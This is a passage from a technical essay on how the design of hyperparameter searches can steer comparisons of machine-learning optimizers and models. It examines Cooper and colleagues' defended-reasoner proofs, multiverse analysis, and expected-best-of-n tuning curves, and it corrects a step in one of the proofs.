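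$$\mathcal{B}_*\,p \;\equiv\; \mathcal{B}_n\,p \;\wedge\; \neg\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}_n \neg p.$$

The defended reasoner believes $p$ only if the naive reasoner believes $p$ and the demon could not have led the naive reasoner to believe not-$p$ within $t$.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the demon can bring the defended reasoner to $p$ within $t$ and can also bring it to not-$p$ within $t$.

1. By definition, being able to reach $\mathcal{B}_*\,p$ means being able to reach a position where $\mathcal{B}_n\,p$ and $\neg\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}_n \neg p$ are both true. Keeping only the second half gives $\Diamond_t \neg\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}_n \neg p$.
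2. An axiom that Cooper and colleagues call symmetry lets them drop the outer $\Diamond_t$, which leaves $\neg\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}_n \neg p$.
3. Being able to reach $\mathcal{B}_*\neg p$ means, again by definition, being able to reach $\mathcal{B}_n \neg p$. That gives $\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}_n \neg p$, which contradicts step 2.

Everything except step 2 is routine. The symmetry axiom, in the form the proof needs, is

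$$\Diamond_s \neg\Diamond_t\, q \;\rightarrow\; \neg\Diamond_t\, q.$$

In words, if the demon can get to a position from which $q$ is out of reach within $t$, then $q$ was already out of reach within $t$. Cooper and colleagues admit that the axiom's two sides don't sound equivalent in English. They defend it by appealing to the budget, saying that if the demon can't bring something about in time $t$, "that's the end of it".

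Whether they are right depends on what logs the demon starts with. Suppose it has none and could bring about $q$ within $t$. Whatever it does next, it can later erase everything, which takes no time, and follow its original strategy from the beginning. So it can always still bring about $q$ within $t$, and the axiom holds.

Suppose that the demon already has two old logs, each of which took 1,000 hours to make, and that $t$ is 10 hours. One log leads the naive reasoner to $p$ and the other to not-$p$, and no shorter search would lead to either conclusion. The demon erases the log for not-$p$ and hands over the other, so the naive reasoner believes $p$. The demon could not produce another log for not-$p$ in 10 hours, so the defended reasoner believes $p$ as well. If the demon erases the log for $p$ instead, the defended reasoner believes not-$p$. The demon has steered the defended reasoner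 without running any new search, and both the axiom and the guarantee fail.

The axiom would still fail if deletion were banned. If the naive reasoner pools all the logs and compares the best runs, adding the wide CIFAR-10 search could permanently rule out the conclusion that Adam is worse, even though the demon could have produced that conclusion earlier with the narrow search. When the demon starts with no logs, the axiom holds because the demon can delete the logs it has added and return to the start.

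The result is correct if the demon starts with no saved runs, so that $t$ covers every search it ever ran, including those it erased. A reader choosing $t$ should therefore account for earlier runs. A laboratory can select among years of saved runs in an afternoon, and a budget based on how long one new search takes would leave those runs out.

### What the defended reasoner gives up

The proof by itself establishes very little, because a reader who never concludes anything about optimizers also meets the condition. The defended reasoner does better because it keeps every naive conclusion whose opposite the demon could not have produced. When the demon could have produced both conclusions, the reasoner keeps neither.

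On CIFAR-10, that leaves the defended reasoner with no opinion. Whichever search it sees, narrow or wide, it notes that the demon could have produced the other. This is too cautious. The algebra shows that Adam with a large $\epsilon$ can imitate heavy ball, so the wide search deserves more weight. The definition gives it that weight only if the naive reasoner already does. A person who uses the algebra when reading logs has a different rule $\mathcal{F}$, and the demon may be unable to steer them.

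The defended reasoner can also violate one of the axioms of belief. Suppose the naive reasoner believes $p$ and that $p$ implies $q$, and therefore believes $q$. Suppose also that the demon has another log that would lead the naive reasoner to believe not-$q$ but leave it undecided about $p$. The defended reasoner must then give up $q$, but it may still believe both $p$ and that $p$ implies $q$. Cooper and colleagues' definition of a non-deceptive procedure includes the axioms of belief, so a full proof would have to rule this case out.

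Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a more practical difficulty. It is hard to work out whether $\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}_n \neg p$ is true, because that requires knowing the results of every search the demon could run within time $t$. They therefore build a separate defence using random search, which a person can run in practice.

### Modelling the whole space of choices

Cooper and colleagues use demons and modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) because, they argue, bias in these comparisons comes from people's choice of search settings as well as from statistical sources. In the example with handwritten digits, their rule for drawing conclusions included a test of statistical significance, and the two grids still gave opposite results.

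That is a good argument against relying on a significance test within one search, but researchers can still use statistics by making the choice of settings part of what they sample. Bell, Kampman and colleagues did this in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022). They describe the two earlier reversals of the CIFAR-10 result as "proof by existence". Finding one region where Adam does at least as well is enough to refute a general claim, but it gives little idea of how the optimizers usually compare.

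Their method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology. In 2016 Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and two colleagues re-examined a study of how the menstrual cycle and relationship status affect women's political preferences. They listed the reasonable alternatives to each decision the researchers had made and repeated the analysis for every combination. The reported effect depended heavily on those decisions, especially how the researchers defined "single".

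Machine learning has too many combinations of settings to run them all, and some settings, like the learning rate, vary continuously. Bell and colleagues therefore train at a limited number of settings and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the result at every other setting and how uncertain each estimate is. They next try the settings that would most reduce the total uncertainty across the space. Ordinary tuning would instead try the settings it expects to score best and keep only the best result.

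Bell and colleagues modelled the difference in test accuracy between SGD with momentum and Adam on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and $\epsilon$ from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$. SGD did better over a large middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and also at the highest rates, though the estimates there were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference, and $\epsilon$ for almost none. They conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little if the learning rate is appropriate, and that someone with a small budget should probably not use it to tune $\epsilon$.

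The result for $\epsilon$ is compatible with that of Cooper and colleagues because the two groups searched different ranges. Bell and colleagues searched only up to $10^{-4}$, far below the values that produced the reversal, and the two groups agree for small values. Bell and colleagues allow that a much more extensive search might find a modest gain from tuning $\epsilon$.

Their comparison also gives both optimizers the same learning rate at each point. In the 2017 study, the best rates for the two were more than a thousandfold apart, so a rate that suits one will usually be bad for the other. Part of Adam's lead at low rates is probably due to SGD learning too slowly. The analysis is a good guide to which optimizer wins at a given learning rate, but most papers claim that one method wins after each has been tuned separately.

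The result of averaging over a space of choices also depends on how the researcher measures the space. The learning rates below 0.001, where Adam did better, make up a quarter of Bell and colleagues' range on a logarithmic scale but less than 0.1% of it on a linear one. The logarithmic scale is the sensible choice for learning rates, but for many other decisions, such as which dataset to use, no scale is obviously right. The demon doesn't face this problem because it needs only one working strategy for each conclusion, no matter what proportion of strategies would work.

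Bell and colleagues expect the criticism that the search space "is itself a choice". They reply that choosing which settings to vary, and within what bounds, is more principled than choosing individual points, and that it makes the researcher's assumptions explicit. Their approach works well against the steering in the WikiText-2 example, because a model of the whole range of learning rates would not depend on how a grid is spaced. But it doesn't help with CIFAR-10, where the conclusion depended on the bounds.

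Their other main example is batch size, the number of training examples used for each update. Earlier studies disagreed about whether networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues ran 224 trials across three models and three datasets, and found that on two of the datasets accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. They concluded that, once they accounted for the learning rate, there was no consistent evidence that large batches hurt performance on new data. Careful groups could therefore have reached opposite results by pairing batch sizes and learning rates differently.

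The statistical support is weaker than that summary suggests. The researchers dropped the 124 trials that failed or didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data, though others might have chosen a different cutoff. The remaining trials favored, by less than two to one, a model in which batch size and learning rate interact. Without the third dataset, on which no network had learned anything useful, the ratio was about three to one. The researchers had said they would keep sampling until the ratio was conclusive.

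All the experiments in the paper together took 1,138 GPU hours and cost only about $775. A reader who doubts the bounds can widen them and add more trials to the same model, whereas the general definition of the defended reasoner doesn't provide a calculation like this. But a demon that could choose the bounds could steer a multiverse analysis too, just as it could steer a procedure whose allowed settings it had written. With both methods, somebody has to decide, before seeing the results, which settings a reasonable person might have used.

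## A random search built to resist steering, and its limits

Nobody can run the general recipe for a defended reasoner as it stands, so Cooper and colleagues offer a version based on random search. This version limits how much the search settings may vary and accepts a conclusion only if it turns up many times.

The paper proves that no demon with a given budget can steer this version of random search to opposite conclusions. The published proof contains an easily repaired mistake. A more serious problem is that the limit on search settings excludes the change that reversed the CIFAR-10 result.

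### One long search, split into groups

Suppose a naive reasoner draws conclusions from $K$ random trials. The defended reasoner asks for a single log of $K \times R$ trials, all drawn from one sampling distribution. It splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, shows each group separately to the naive reasoner, and believes only the conclusions that the naive reasoner reaches for every group. If it gets several logs, or one of the wrong length, it concludes nothing. To compare two optimizers, a researcher can have each trial draw settings for both and train a model with each.

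The split works because the trials in a random search are independent draws from the same distribution, so any ten of them form a smaller random search. Ten points from a grid are not a smaller version of that grid.

When every group must agree, the number of trials needed to steer the result grows very quickly with the number of groups. Suppose two optimizers are equally good and a group of ten trials favors each of them half the time. A demon that needs one favorable group gets it after two attempts on average. If it needs 53 favorable groups in the same log, it takes about $2^{53}$ attempts, or roughly $5 \times 10^{18}$ trials, compared with 530 for an honest researcher who runs the search once.

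Under the general recipe, a reader could believe $p$ and believe that $p$ implies $q$, yet not believe $q$. Splitting the log also removes this logical flaw, because if every group supports both premises, the naive reasoner has already concluded $q$ from every group.

### How far apart two searches may be

The demon can draw new trials, and it can also change the distribution it draws them from. If it could change the distribution freely, it might find one under which nearly every group of trials favors $p$ and another under which nearly every group favors not-$p$. The defence must therefore limit how much any two allowed distributions can differ.

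The bound uses the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define as the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over hyperparameter settings $\lambda$,

$$D_\infty(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \ln \max_\lambda \frac{\mu(\lambda)}{\nu(\lambda)}.$$

For continuous settings, densities replace probabilities. If the divergence between any two allowed distributions is at most $\gamma$, no set of hyperparameter values can be more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely under one as under the other.

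With $\gamma = 0.1$ that ratio is about 1.105, which leaves very little freedom. Two researchers might agree on an overall range of learning rates, but one favors the lower half and the other the upper half. To stay within the bound, each must draw 95% of trials from the whole range and can aim only the other 5% at the favored half. One search then puts 52.5% of its trials in the lower half, and the other puts 47.5% there.

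Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence between independent sequences is the sum of the divergences between their individual draws, so the bound for $K$ trials is $\gamma K$. In a group of ten trials, the demon can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely by switching distributions if $\gamma = 0.1$, and at most about 22,000 times as likely if $\gamma = 1$.

### The theorem and a repaired proof

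The theorem states that if any two allowed distributions have a divergence of at most $\gamma$, the defended search is non-deceptive for a budget of $t$ trials whenever

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

In other words, a demon that starts with no saved logs cannot have both belief in $p$ and belief in not-$p$ within its reach.

The proof begins with a single group of $K$ trials. Let $Q$ be the highest probability, over all allowed distributions, that the group leads the naive reasoner to conclude $p$. Let $Q'$ be the same for not-$p$, and let $y = e^{-\gamma K}$, a number between 0 and 1.

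Take the distribution that is best for $p$. The naive reasoner never believes both $p$ and not-$p$, so under this distribution a group leads to not-$p$ with probability at most $1 - Q$. Switching to the distribution that is best for not-$p$ can multiply that probability by at most $e^{\gamma K}$. Hence $Q' \le e^{\gamma K}(1 - Q)$, or

$$1 - Q \ge y\,Q', \qquad \text{and by the same argument} \qquad 1 - Q' \ge y\,Q.$$

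Adding the two inequalities gives

$$Q + Q' \le \frac{2}{1 + y}.$$

At least one of $Q$ and $Q'$ is at most $1/(1+y)$, so the demon may be very good at producing one of the two conclusions, but not both.

Now consider the whole log. All $R$ groups favor $p$ with probability $Q^R$, so the demon needs $1/Q^R$ attempts on average. Each attempt takes $KR$ trials. If the demon can reach $p$ within $t$, then $KR/Q^R \le t$, which means that $Q$ is at least $(KR/t)^{1/R}$. If it can also reach not-$p$ within $t$, the same holds for $Q'$. Together with the bound on their sum, this requires

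$$\left(\frac{KR}{t}\right)^{1/R} \le \frac{1}{1+y}.$$

The rest of the proof is meant to show that this inequality is false when $R$ is as large as the theorem demands. To simplify the right-hand side, Cooper and colleagues replace it with $e^{-y}$, claiming that $1/(1+y) \le e^{-y}$. The claim has the direction reversed, because $e^y$ is at least $1 + y$. At $y = 1$, for example, $1/(1+y)$ is 0.5 and $e^{-y}$ is about 0.37.

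Replacing $e$ with 2 fixes it. The curve $2^y$ bends upward and meets the line $1 + y$ at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, so it lies below the line between those points. Therefore $1/(1+y) \le 2^{-y}$ for every value $y$ can take here.

With that change, set $\beta = Ry$ and raise both sides to the power $1/y$. The inequality that the demon has to satisfy becomes

$$\left(\frac{K\beta}{t\,y}\right)^{1/\beta} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

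If $R$ equals the value in the theorem, then $\beta^2 = ty/K$, and the expression in the brackets is exactly $1/\beta$. If we write $x$ for $1/\beta$, the demon needs $x^x \le 1/2$. But $x^x$ is at least $e^{-1/e}$, about 0.69, so the demon cannot succeed. A larger $R$ makes the left side larger than this $x^x$, so rounding $R$ up to a whole number is safe. The theorem is therefore correct as published, including its constants.

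### What the guarantee costs

The honest researcher has to run $KR$ trials, a number that depends heavily on $\gamma$. The table below uses groups of ten and a demon limited to 10,000 trials. Its last two columns use the inequality with $1/(1+y)$, before the proof simplifies it. The demon fails whenever $KR(1+y)^R > t$, which often happens at a much smaller $R$ than the theorem requires.

| $\gamma$ | Largest ratio per trial | Groups required by the theorem | Trials in the log | Groups required by the direct inequality | Trials in the log |
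|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 320 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 53 | 530 | 14 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 386 | 3,860 | 224 | 2,240 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4,694 | 46,940 | 958 | 9,580 |

In the last row, the theorem requires the honest researcher's log to be almost five times the demon's whole budget. A log of that size is certainly safe from a demon with 10,000 trials, but only because the demon cannot run enough trials to produce one. The theorem is informative only when its log is smaller than the demon's budget, which happens when $t$ exceeds $K e^{\gamma K}$. For groups of ten, that threshold is 27 trials at $\gamma = 0.1$ and about 220,000 at $\gamma = 1$. The direct inequality does only slightly better at $\gamma = 1$, where the log must still be 96% of the demon's budget.

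For small $\gamma$, the defence needs fewer groups than the published theorem suggests. Cooper and colleagues point out that the size of the log grows only with the square root of the demon's budget. To satisfy the direct inequality with $K$ and $\gamma$ fixed, the log has to grow only logarithmically with the budget. At $\gamma = 0.1$, multiplying the budget by 100 raises the theorem's requirement from 53 groups to 522, and the direct requirement from 14 to 27.

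Some of that saving depends on requiring the formal demon to finish every search it starts. A researcher can instead watch results arrive and stop at the first group that disagrees. To withstand this, the search at $\gamma = 0.1$ needs 18 groups instead of 14, which is still far fewer than 53.

A researcher who cuts the disagreeing groups out of the log and joins the rest would need far fewer trials. If each group is equally likely to agree or disagree, about 106 groups are enough to collect 53 that agree. The demon can't do this, because its rules let it erase whole logs but not edit them. In practice the rule has to be enforced, and rerunning the experiment does help here, because anyone who starts the search from the published seed will find the missing trials.

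The row for $\gamma = 0$ describes a researcher who fixes the sampling distribution before seeing any results. This researcher can steer only by repeating the whole search until chance produces the desired result, and eighty trials in eight groups are enough to prevent that. This is probably the most useful case of the theorem, because a research community could agree on one distribution for a standard task and ask everyone to use it.

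Requiring every group to agree can hide a real advantage even when nobody is cheating. Suppose A really is better and wins 90% of groups of ten. Eight groups will all favor A about 43% of the time, but 53 groups will do so only about 0.4% of the time, so the defended reasoner will nearly always miss a large and consistent advantage. A researcher can choose a larger $K$ to make each group more reliable, but $K$ also appears in the exponent $\gamma K$, so the required $R$ grows quickly unless $\gamma$ is close to zero.

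### Ranges that do not overlap

The theorem does not apply to the reversal on CIFAR-10. The narrow search kept $\epsilon$ at its default of $10^{-8}$, so as a sampling distribution it gives that value a probability of 1, while a search that draws $\epsilon$ from a continuous range gives it a probability of 0. The ratio of these probabilities is infinite, so $\gamma$ is infinite and no finite $R$ satisfies the condition.

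The same thing happens whenever one distribution covers values that another leaves out. The theorem requires the bound to hold in both directions. Van Erven and Harremoës calculate the divergence of a distribution from a wider one that contains it. For a search restricted to half of its original probability, this divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which looks manageable for small groups. The divergence from the wide search to the narrow one is infinite, because the wide search can produce settings that the narrow one never will.

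This gap in the proof matters because adding groups gives no protection against a change of range. If the demon fixes $\epsilon$ at its default, Adam will tend to fall behind in every group, since every group comes from the same narrow search. If the demon uses large values of $\epsilon$ and scales the learning rate to match, Adam will tend to keep up in every group. Both $Q$ and $Q'$ are then close to 1. With 53 groups, the demon runs 530 trials and gets whichever conclusion it wants on the first or second attempt.

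Requiring every allowed search to cover the same values of $\epsilon$ with nearly the same probabilities would restore the guarantee, but whoever set that requirement would already have decided the outcome of the comparison.

Most of the steering described so far changes which values the search can reach, so the theorem does not rule it out. Examples are stopping the range of learning rates too soon, copying a default from an old paper, tuning an extra hyperparameter for one method, and choosing between two grids of round numbers. The theorem does rule out repeating a search until it gives a lucky result, as well as small shifts of emphasis within an agreed range.

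Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, writing that the guarantees would carry over to other tasks as long as there is an upper bound on how far the search settings can control the hyperparameters. They also say that no single defence suits every task, and that researchers should be explicit about how they chose their search settings. That advice is sound, but readers must still judge the range for themselves, which the guarantee was supposed to make less necessary.

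### A looser test on handwritten digits

In their experiments, Cooper and colleagues dropped the requirement that all the groups agree. They also drew overlapping subsamples from one pool of runs instead of dividing it into separate groups, because subsampling is easier. The theorem doesn't cover either change, so the results illustrate the idea but don't test the guarantee.

An early version of the paper used the handwritten-digit images on which two grids had ranked Nesterov momentum and heavy ball in opposite orders. The researchers ran 125 random trials and drew 10,000 subsamples of 11. In each subsample, the optimizer with the best result won. They accepted a conclusion only if it held in at least 90% of the subsamples.

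| Comparison | Share of subsamples won | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov and heavy ball | 47.52% to 52.48% | none |
| Adam and heavy ball | 0.83% to 99.17% | heavy ball is better |
| Nesterov and Adam | 94.91% to 5.09% | Nesterov is better |

The random search gave no clear winner in the comparison whose result had changed with the choice of grid, so the defence worked as intended. The almost even split is good evidence that the earlier rankings came from where the grid points happened to fall.

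The result for Adam is harder to accept as a general finding. Adam can imitate heavy ball, so with enough tuning it should do at least as well, yet it lost in 99% of the subsamples. The vote must therefore reflect the range of settings searched for Adam, or how rarely 11 trials found good ones. High agreement across subsamples shows that the result is stable for that search, but not that the search covered the right settings.

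### Two hundred runs per optimizer on CIFAR-10

In the later version, Cooper and colleagues returned to the CIFAR-10 comparison and ran SGD, heavy ball and Adam 200 times each with random settings. They again drew 10,000 subsamples of 11, but this time they took a majority vote within each subsample. Each item in the vote appears to compare two single training runs, so the vote does not compare the optimizers' best runs.

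SGD failed to beat Adam in 78.8% of the subsamples, and heavy ball failed to beat Adam in 83.2%. What a reader may conclude depends on the level of agreement they require:

| Required agreement | SGD against Adam | Heavy ball against Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | SGD is not better | heavy ball is not better |
| 0.8 | no conclusion | heavy ball is not better |
| 0.9 | no conclusion | no conclusion |

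The procedure does not return the 2017 conclusion, that the non-adaptive optimizers are better, at any of these thresholds. To that extent it worked as intended. But the thresholds give three different sets of conclusions from the same runs, and the published logs show that the votes depend heavily on the ranges the researchers chose.

They chose the range for Adam's $\epsilon$ with a pilot search. They began with powers of ten from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{12}$, trained once at each value, and repeatedly narrowed the range toward the best results. The final range was $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$, although every value in the log lies between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$. They then drew the ratio of the learning rate to $\epsilon$ from the range 0.5 to 0.7, so that the steps would not be too small.

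At these values, Adam behaves like heavy ball with a learning rate of $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\epsilon$. If $\beta_1$ was at its default of 0.9, Adam's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for $\eta/\epsilon$ corresponds to heavy-ball learning rates from 0.05 to 0.07.

| | Heavy ball | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, in heavy ball's terms | 0 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Momentum | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Runs that ended at 10% accuracy | 65 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
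| Lowest and highest accuracy | 10.00% and 92.44% | 91.01% and 92.14% |

Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy, so about a third of heavy ball's runs learned nothing useful. Another ten ended below 85%. The failures cluster at high learning rates or high momentum. No run with a learning rate below 0.5 and momentum below 0.8 ended at 10%. Chance matters too, since two runs logged with a learning rate of 0.65 and momentum of 0.66 scored 92.06% and 10.00%.

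None of Adam's runs fell in this region. In effect, the experiment compared heavy ball over a wide range with heavy ball over a narrow range that a pilot search had found to be good. One heavy ball run with a learning rate of 0.07 and momentum of 0.89, close to where Adam was operating, reached 92.06%.

With the runs paired as in the published logs, heavy ball beats Adam in about 80 of the 200 pairs. All of those wins come from the 125 pairs in which heavy ball trained properly, so it won about 64% of those 125. If the vote used only those pairs, heavy ball would win more than 80% of the subsamples of 11, and a reader with a threshold of 0.8 would conclude that heavy ball is better than Adam.

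Removing failed runs after seeing them would also be steering, so nobody should take the reversed verdict as the true one. But a researcher could have avoided most of the failures by choosing a smaller range beforehand, after a pilot search like the one for Adam. Whether Adam wins the vote depends on how much of heavy ball's range consists of settings that don't work.

The best runs also rank the optimizers differently from the vote. Heavy ball's best was 92.44%, SGD's was 92.33% and Adam's was 92.14%. Eleven of heavy ball's runs beat every one of Adam's. Each optimizer's best is the highest of 200 test accuracies and so benefits from luck, which makes the differences weak evidence that heavy ball is better. The rankings can differ because the vote compares typical runs drawn from two ranges, whereas a claim that one optimizer outperforms another is usually about what each achieves after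 tuning.

The size of the subsamples also affects the conclusion. Drawing 10,000 of them only estimates how often a vote of a given size would go each way, and adds no evidence to the original 200 pairs. With Adam ahead or level in about 60% of the pairs, a vote on one pair would favor it 60% of the time, and a vote on 101 pairs would favor it at least 98% of the time. Someone could therefore move from no conclusion at a threshold of 0.75 to a firm conclusion at 0.9 by using larger subsamples, without training another network.

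A plain majority vote on 11 of the logged pairs should favor Adam about 76% of the time, not the published 83.2%. Some detail of the published vote may explain the gap, but the gap matters because 76% is below the threshold of 0.8, so the vote would no longer support the conclusion about heavy ball.

Cooper and colleagues noticed heavy ball's failures and see them as an argument for their method. A reader who saw only a single run at 10% might wrongly conclude that heavy ball is a poor optimizer, and collecting many runs guards against that. Cooper and colleagues also say that the range they used is the one that gives heavy ball its best results, around 92%. Both points are fair, but a vote protects against one bad run much better than against 65 bad runs, and an optimizer can typically perform poorly across a range that contains its best settings.

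Their practical advice is to extend a search space until performance starts to get worse. This is good advice for comparing best runs, because poor trials use computing time but cannot lower the maximum. In a vote between individual runs, however, each poor trial counts against the optimizer, so following the advice more thoroughly for one optimizer makes it look worse.

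## Reporting the best run: how the number of trials decides the winner

Comparing each method's best run avoids the problem with the vote, but the best score tends to improve with more trials, so the result depends on how many trials each method got.

### Two text classifiers that change places

In *Show Your Work*, the 2019 survey of what language-processing papers disclose, Jesse Dodge and colleagues also compared logistic regression with a convolutional neural network (CNN). The task was to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They ran 50 random trials of each model. The CNN's best run had a validation accuracy of 40.5% and logistic regression's had 39.8%, so comparing only the best runs would favor the CNN.

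With fewer than about 10 trials each, however, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. Its scores varied less, so even a short search usually found a decent setting. Each trial also took much less time than a CNN trial, which a count of trials doesn't show. One CNN run took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while logistic regression took about 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so all 50 of its trials took about as long as two of the CNN's.

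In another experiment, the group measured the budget in time and compared ways of turning words into numbers for a classifier. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers, while ELMo, a pretrained network, gives it numbers that depend on the surrounding sentence. An earlier study had recommended keeping ELMo's weights frozen rather than training them further on the new task.

| Time for the whole search | Option with the highest expected accuracy |
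|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | GloVe alone |
| About 6 hours to 1 day | GloVe and frozen ELMo |
| 10 days | GloVe and ELMo with further training |

The earlier recommendation holds only in the middle row. Training times largely explain the first row. A run with frozen ELMo took almost two hours and a run with GloVe alone took 27 minutes, so in two hours a researcher could try one setting with frozen ELMo or four with GloVe alone.

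### Calculating the expected best of n trials

Nobody has to repeat a search to draw these curves, because one random search contains enough information to estimate how shorter ones would have gone. Let $F(v)$ be the fraction of its scores that are at or below $v$, and $F(v^-)$ the fraction strictly below $v$. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are. The trials are independent, so this has probability $F(v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that the best is below $v$ leaves the probability that it is exactly $v$. The expected best score is therefore

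$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\bigl[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\bigr].$$

Suppose method A scores 78, 79, 80, 80 and 81 in five trials, and method B scores 60, 65, 70, 85 and 86. For two trials of B, the chance that the best score is 86 is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, the chance that it is 85 is $0.8^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.28$, and so on for the lower scores.

| Trials | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
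|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |

A is the better choice with one or two trials, and B is better with three or more. A table of best runs would show only 81 against 86.

### Unequal budgets

Extra trials can give one of two identical methods a large lead. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 trials is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. The method with 100 trials then leads by about one standard deviation on average, or nearly two points if the standard deviation is two points. Retraining each method's best setting with new seeds would remove the lead if it came from lucky seeds, but not if the longer search had found a better setting.

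*Show Your Work* points out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, more trials should only extend its lead, whereas a win for the method with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both. For example, Melis and colleagues (2018) tuned an LSTM language model over 1,500 rounds, so a new model that loses to it after a shorter search may just need more tuning. The same ambiguity arises in the common case where a heavily tuned new method beats a barely tuned baseline.

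Two methods can have the same search budget even though more effort has gone into tuning one of them. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience with a popular method may have narrowed the ranges people search for it, and nobody records that experience as part of the budget.

Dodge and colleagues also read the curves in reverse, to estimate how many trials it would take to match a published score. They did this for four models from a paper on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest model needed about 2 trials, the paper's own model about 20, and BiDAF, a question-answering model, 55, or 18 days on a graphics card. They had to choose the search spaces themselves, and they suspect that the original researchers tuned by hand, so their numbers are better estimates of how many trials a newcomer would need than of how many the original researchers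 ran.

### A biased formula that makes fewer mistakes

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula underestimates the expected best score on average. It treats the observed scores as the whole population and draws from them with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. A set of $n$ draws may then contain fewer than $n$ different trials. Their correction takes every set of $n$ different trials and averages the best scores:

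$$U_n = \binom{N}{n}^{-1} \sum_{\text{sets of } n} \max(\text{scores in the set}),$$

where $N$ is the number of trials in the search. In the invented example, this gives 80.3 for A and 80.4 for B at two trials, so B already wins at two. The correction adds 0.1 to A and 1.4 to B. The original formula is therefore hardest on methods whose scores vary a lot, which are often the ones that need a longer search.

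Tang and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation based on real news-classification results. An LSTM was truly better than a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron, at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. But the original formula, applied to 25 trials of each, on average put the simpler network ahead.

In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues argued in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that an unbiased estimate can be less accurate because it varies more from sample to sample. They ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler linear classifier, and the CNN had the higher expected score at every budget. They then drew samples of 15 to 30 trials and counted how often each formula wrongly ranked the linear classifier higher. This happened more often with the unbiased formula, so they continued to recommend the original.

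That experiment is also evidence against comparing best runs. The group used each sample to estimate the best score from a search of the same size, so the unbiased estimate was the highest score in the sample. Comparing those highest scores, which is the usual practice, picked the wrong model more often than the biased formula did. However, the experiment covered only one pair of models, and "wrong" here means disagreeing with the result from all 100 trials.

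### How many trials a tuning curve needs

The choice of formula matters less than which trials happened to be run. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) took 25 trials of each network from the news-article data. The LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials under the original formula and after 13 under the unbiased one. With a different sample of 25, the LSTM never overtook the simpler network under either formula.

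A tuning curve plots the expected or typical best score against the number of trials, and it needs error bars. These usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and measures how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap works badly here because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that, at 20 trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

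Lourie and colleagues built confidence bands that have the stated reliability. They begin with a band that contains the whole distribution $F$ with a chosen probability. Raising both edges to the power $k$ gives a band for the distribution of the best of $k$ trials, since that distribution is $F^k$. This second band gives limits for the median, the score that half of all $k$-trial searches would exceed. For the news articles, 25 trials were too few to say which network was better, even using bands with only 50% confidence.

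To bound the curve up to $k$ trials with an 80% confidence band, a researcher needs about $6.25k$ trials. The median best of $k$ trials is the score at which $F^k = 1/2$, and only about $0.69/k$ of all trials do better than that, so only about four of the $6.25k$ trials are likely to exceed it. A 48-trial search therefore supports claims about budgets of up to roughly eight trials, and a claim about 50-trial searches would require more than 300 trials.

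Large differences can show up with fewer trials. Using 48 trials for each model, the group found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at text classification.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, reduced the amount of data needed by assuming a shape for the curve. Close to the best settings, they argue, error rises roughly with the square of the distance from the optimum, plus normally distributed noise from the seed. Without the noise, the probability that a random trial has an error of at most $y$ is

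$$F(y) = \left(\frac{y - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the lowest possible error, $\beta$ is the highest error in the fitted distribution, and $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. It follows that the gap between a typical search's best error and $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $k^{-2/\gamma}$. If $\gamma = 2$, ten times as many trials reduce the gap to a tenth. If $\gamma = 6$, they only roughly halve it.

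The group trained 1,024 models in each of three settings, including a small language model and an image classifier. The version of the formula with noise fit well across a third to a half of the search space. It extrapolated the rest of the curve from 48 trials, with much tighter bands than the 2023 method. But the researcher decides by eye where the formula starts to apply, and that choice could also favor a method.

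Neither method protects against a badly chosen search space. Lourie and colleagues note that any model tunes faster if its search space is small enough. The pilot search that gave Adam a narrow range of good settings on CIFAR-10 would have raised Adam's tuning curve in this way, and the narrow bands around the curve would have made the result look reliable.

### Ranking optimizers at each budget

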